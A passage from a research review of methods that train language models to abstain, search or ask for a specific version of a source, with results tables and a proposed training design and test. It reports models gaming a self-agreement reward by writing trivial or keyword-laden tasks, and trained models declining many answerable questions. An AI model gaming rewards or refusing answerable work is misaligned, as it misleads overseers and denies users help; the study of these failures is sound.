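a = min(1, (1 − c)/(1 − p))

If p is at least c, the model should always attempt an answer, as under the threshold rule. If p is lower, it should still attempt one some of the time. The table shows the two rules for c = 0.8.

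| Chance of success (p) | Threshold rule | GracefulRL's optimum | Errors at that optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Never attempt | Attempt 22% of the time | 20% |
| 0.5 | Never attempt | Attempt 40% of the time | 20% |
| 0.7 | Never attempt | Attempt 67% of the time | 20% |
| 0.9 | Always attempt | Always attempt | 10% |

Below the threshold, the error rate stays at 1 − c no matter how poor the model's memory is. A model that was equally likely to recall the old or the new wording of section 574b would still answer the tenant from memory 40 per cent of the time, and half of those answers would be wrong. To limit errors to 5 per cent, a developer would have to set c at 0.95.

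Real training departs from this rule. The AIME error rate at c = 0.8 was 8.9 per cent, well under the 20 per cent that the rule allows on hard problems. One likely reason is that the model gets only 32 tries at each training problem. If none of them succeeds, the success term has no effect on that update, and training only pushes the model to avoid errors.

That would help with private files, whose contents a model can almost never guess. In theory the model should keep guessing one time in five, but in practice training would probably teach it to stop. The same effect can also bring back the original failure. In the maze with c at 0.8, agents with 16 or 32 tries per update ended up always falling back, while those with 64 still sometimes reached the goal.

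### Learning when to search

A model with a search tool makes a similar choice between recalling an answer and looking it up. If training rewards only right answers, the model may learn to search every time. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Search-R1, a model trained this way. It searched for every question, even though it could have answered 27.6 per cent of them from memory.

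When Lin and colleagues penalised models for each search, the models searched less, but they also stopped searching for things they didn't know. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, minus 0.05 per search, and a wrong answer earned 0. Trained this way, Qwen2.5 3B answered 33.2 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 38.1 per cent for the version that always searched.

AdaSearch trains a model to decide whether to search separately from training it to answer. In the first stage, the model is trained to answer both from memory and with search. The researchers then have it answer each training question several times from memory, and label the question as needing no search if at least half the answers are right. In the second stage, the model learns to predict this label after reasoning. The finished model first decides whether to search, then answers accordingly.

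This reduced searches by 34 to 38 per cent and accuracy by about two points compared with always searching. Qwen2.5 3B scored 36.0 per cent. Llama 3.2 3B scored 39.0 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent when it always searched.

The models still relied too much on memory. When they answered without searching, Qwen was right only about 45 per cent of the time and Llama 53 per cent. The grading was strict about wording, so some answers marked wrong were probably fine, but a tenant would need much higher accuracy. Requiring more than half of the sampled answers to be right made the model search more and improved its accuracy, so a developer could set a stricter standard for statutes than for trivia.

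AdaSearch's labels are especially useful for questions about a specific version, provided that developers grade the sampled answers against that version. If all eight of a model's sampled answers wrongly state that the tenant needed a signed letter, the label will show that the model has to look the rule up, whereas a measure of agreement between the answers would rate the model as certain.

### Rewarding agreement with itself

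In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) train models only on agreement among their own judgements. The model writes tasks that it thinks it can or can't do, then judges eight times whether it can do each one. Its reward is the share of judgements that match the majority, so the method needs almost no outside data.

After 25 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's judgements matched its own earlier classification of a task 43.1 per cent of the time, up from 33.6. The paper's headline figure of 28 per cent is the relative gain. This test is close to what the training rewarded, so an improvement is unsurprising. Better evidence comes from SelfAware, an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, on which Llama's F1 score rose from 56.1 to 63.1 per cent and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 62.2 to 68.3.

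The models also learned to game the reward by writing very easy tasks, needlessly complicated ones, or tasks with keywords that guaranteed agreement. The researchers had to filter out near-duplicates and tasks involving images or video, which a text model can easily classify as beyond its abilities.

This reward could make version errors worse. A model that judges eight times out of eight that it can state the form requirement in section 574b gets the full reward, even if it remembers the wording from 2023. Kale and Dhami describe self-knowledge as knowing the limits of one's knowledge, but their reward measures only whether the model judges those limits consistently.

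### Rewarding a useful request

A model that has learned to abstain may still not tell the user what information is missing. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) point out in *Abstain-R1* that earlier training methods often taught a generic refusal, or encouraged follow-up questions without checking whether they identified the missing information. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to identify it explicitly. One of their examples gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y without defining y. A good reply declines to answer and explains that y is undefined.

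On unanswerable questions, the model earns 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a second model judges that the first has identified what is missing. On answerable questions, it earns 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". The table gives results on the researchers' own test, in per cent.

| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined and named the gap |
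|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B before training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Abstain-R1 without the −1 penalty | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Abstain-R1 without worked examples | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B with five examples in the prompt | 70.8 | 15.0 | 66.2 | 60.1 |

Without the penalty for declining answerable questions, the model declined more than a third of them. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on about 4,600 worked examples. A version that skipped this step declined almost as often but could rarely explain what information was missing. The 0.7 reward for identifying the missing information made less difference, raising the share of good explanations from 50.2 to 55.1 per cent.

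A larger model did better on this measure with five examples in its prompt. Developers of large models should therefore try examples in the prompt before paying for training.

The reward is poorly suited to teaching source requests because it penalises "I don't know" on every question that has an answer. A model that recognises such a question but doesn't know the answer does best by guessing. The tenant's question has an answer in the current wording of section 574b, so a model would lose a point for asking for that wording but nothing for guessing wrongly. To teach source requests, the reward would have to depend on whether the model can answer reliably from what it remembers and the text it has been given.

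Training also stops at the request. The model never receives the missing information, so it gets no practice in using it.

### What happened outside the training setting

Thakur and colleagues included Abstain-R1 in their Minecraft test, along with two Trust-Align models, which other researchers had trained to answer only from retrieved documents. Each model had one search of the old wiki.

Trust-Align 3B correctly abstained on 89.3 per cent of the questions about later additions to the game, compared with 35.7 per cent for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6 per cent of the answerable questions, and its accuracy across all the answerable questions fell from 49.1 to 22.7 per cent. The original model had scored 43.2 per cent on the 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, so abstaining on them lost many correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter version showed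 the same pattern.

Abstain-R1 did better, with 87.7 per cent correct abstentions and attempts at 73.1 per cent of the answerable questions. Much of this came from its prompt. With the same prompt, the original model reached 75.7 per cent correct abstentions and attempted 75.9 per cent of the answerable questions. Training therefore raised correct abstentions by 12 points and lowered attempts by about 3 points.

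Thakur and colleagues conclude that training moved the models along the existing trade-off without improving on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no special training for abstention, matched Abstain-R1's rate and attempted more of the answerable questions. The test was somewhat unfair to all three trained models because it let them combine memory with retrieved text. Trust-Align was trained to ignore its memory, and Abstain-R1 was trained without retrieved documents.

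### A proposed training design

None of these methods teaches a model to ask for a specific version of a text, read it and then answer. The design below is an untested proposal for doing so.

The questions would come from artifacts with complete version histories, such as Python libraries and dated statutes. Developers would pair each question about a detail that changed with one about a detail that stayed the same, similar to the evolving and stable functions in *LibEvoBench*. For section 574b, they could ask whether the tenant may object by email, and also how long before the end of the tenancy he must object, which the 2024 act didn't change. They could add invented configuration files and cooperative articles, whose contents no model can have memorised.

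The model would get each question three times: with no source, with the right source and with the wrong version of the source. The table shows the reply that training should encourage in each case.

| Text supplied | Detail that changed | Detail that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ask for the text, unless memory is reliable for that version | Answer from memory if reliable |
| Right version | Answer from the text | Answer from the text |
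| Wrong version | Point out the mismatch and ask for the right text | Answer if memory is reliable, and mention the mismatch |

Most of the supplied texts would show their date or release, so that the model could spot a mismatch. A few would leave this out, to teach the model to ask which version it has been given.

A simulated user would hold the right text and supply it when the model asks clearly enough. The user would send the text if asked for "Section 574b(1) as in force on 20 February 2025", but would answer "please send more details" with "Which details?" In some conversations, the user would not be able to find the text or would send the wrong version. The model would then have to check what it receives, and abstain if it still can't answer.

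The basic reward would be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus k for each request. Abstaining would earn a partial reward, c, when the user can't supply the text. Asking would then increase the expected reward when the source raises the chance of a correct answer by more than k. The size of k should reflect how much harm errors do and how much trouble requests cause. On this scale, the earlier worked examples give a k of about 0.30 when users catch most errors and 0.05 when they miss most of them.

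This reward is unlikely to be enough by itself, because Lin and colleagues tried a very similar one, a simple deduction for searches, and it failed. It would be safer to train the model first to answer from memory and from supplied texts. Developers would then sample its answers from memory, grade them against the version in the question, and use the results as labels to teach it when to ask. They would reward whole conversations only after that. They should also update the labels as the model learns, because Lin and colleagues suspect that out-of-date labels weakened another method they tried.

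The model might still learn to ask for the source when it could have answered from memory, just as the agent in the maze learned to go to the safe square instead of the goal. GracefulRL's objective could help if it counts a correct answer without a request as success and a correct answer after a request as a fallback. Questions about invented private files would need the ordinary reward, because a model has almost no chance of answering them without seeing the file.

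### How the training could fail

Several failures are likely enough for developers to plan for them:

- *Always asking.* If the model is nearly always right with the source and requests are cheap, asking about everything earns a high reward. The questions about unchanged details should expose this, and a larger deduction should reduce it.
- *Asking for text already given.* The model may learn that certain questions call for a request and make one without reading its context. The simulated user should reply that the text is already there, and the request should still lose points.
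- *Hardly ever asking.* Too large a deduction teaches the model to guess, as happened with searches.
- *Asking for everything.* A model could demand the whole Civil Code to be safe. The deduction should grow with the length of the text requested.
- *Trusting whatever arrives.* If the simulated user never makes a mistake, the model has no reason to check the version it receives.
- *Memorising what changed.* The model may learn that section 574b needs a request without learning why, and then fail on a statute it hasn't practised.

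### A matched test

To detect memorising, the test should use libraries and statutes that were not in this training, including some that changed after the model's knowledge cutoff. It should present each question in the same three forms and pair changed details with unchanged ones. The two details in each pair should be about equally well known, so that a gap in results between them can't be due to familiarity alone.

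The wording of the questions must not reveal which details changed. Thakur and colleagues rejected questions that contained words such as "new" and "recently" or named a month. They then checked whether a simple classifier could still tell answerable from unanswerable questions by their phrasing. The classifier scored 0.57, where random guessing would score 0.5.

The test would report the rates of errors, source requests, needless requests and premise denials for each of the six combinations of supplied text and type of detail. It would list anachronisms as a separate category of error, and count a premise denial even when an answer follows it.

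To count needless requests, researchers have to rerun the model without letting it ask for the source. One correct answer might be luck, so they should collect several and call the request needless if most are correct.

A language model could do much of the labelling. Thakur and colleagues used one that agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96 per cent of a sample of 70 responses. Most of the disagreements were over replies that admitted ignorance and then denied that the thing existed, so the labelling instructions should cover that case explicitly.

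The test needs all four rates because a bad model can do well on any one of them. A model that always asks for the source would make few errors and few premise denials, while one that never asks would make no needless requests. A model that denies the existence of anything unfamiliar would seem cautious if the test counted its denials as abstentions.

Researchers should compare the trained model with the original using the same prompt, and also with the original after adding a few examples to that prompt. Otherwise they might credit training with an improvement that came from the prompt, which could easily have happened with Abstain-R1. Training would be worthwhile if it reduced errors on changed details without adding needless requests for the source on unchanged ones. If requests rose together for both kinds of detail, the model would only have learned to ask more often.
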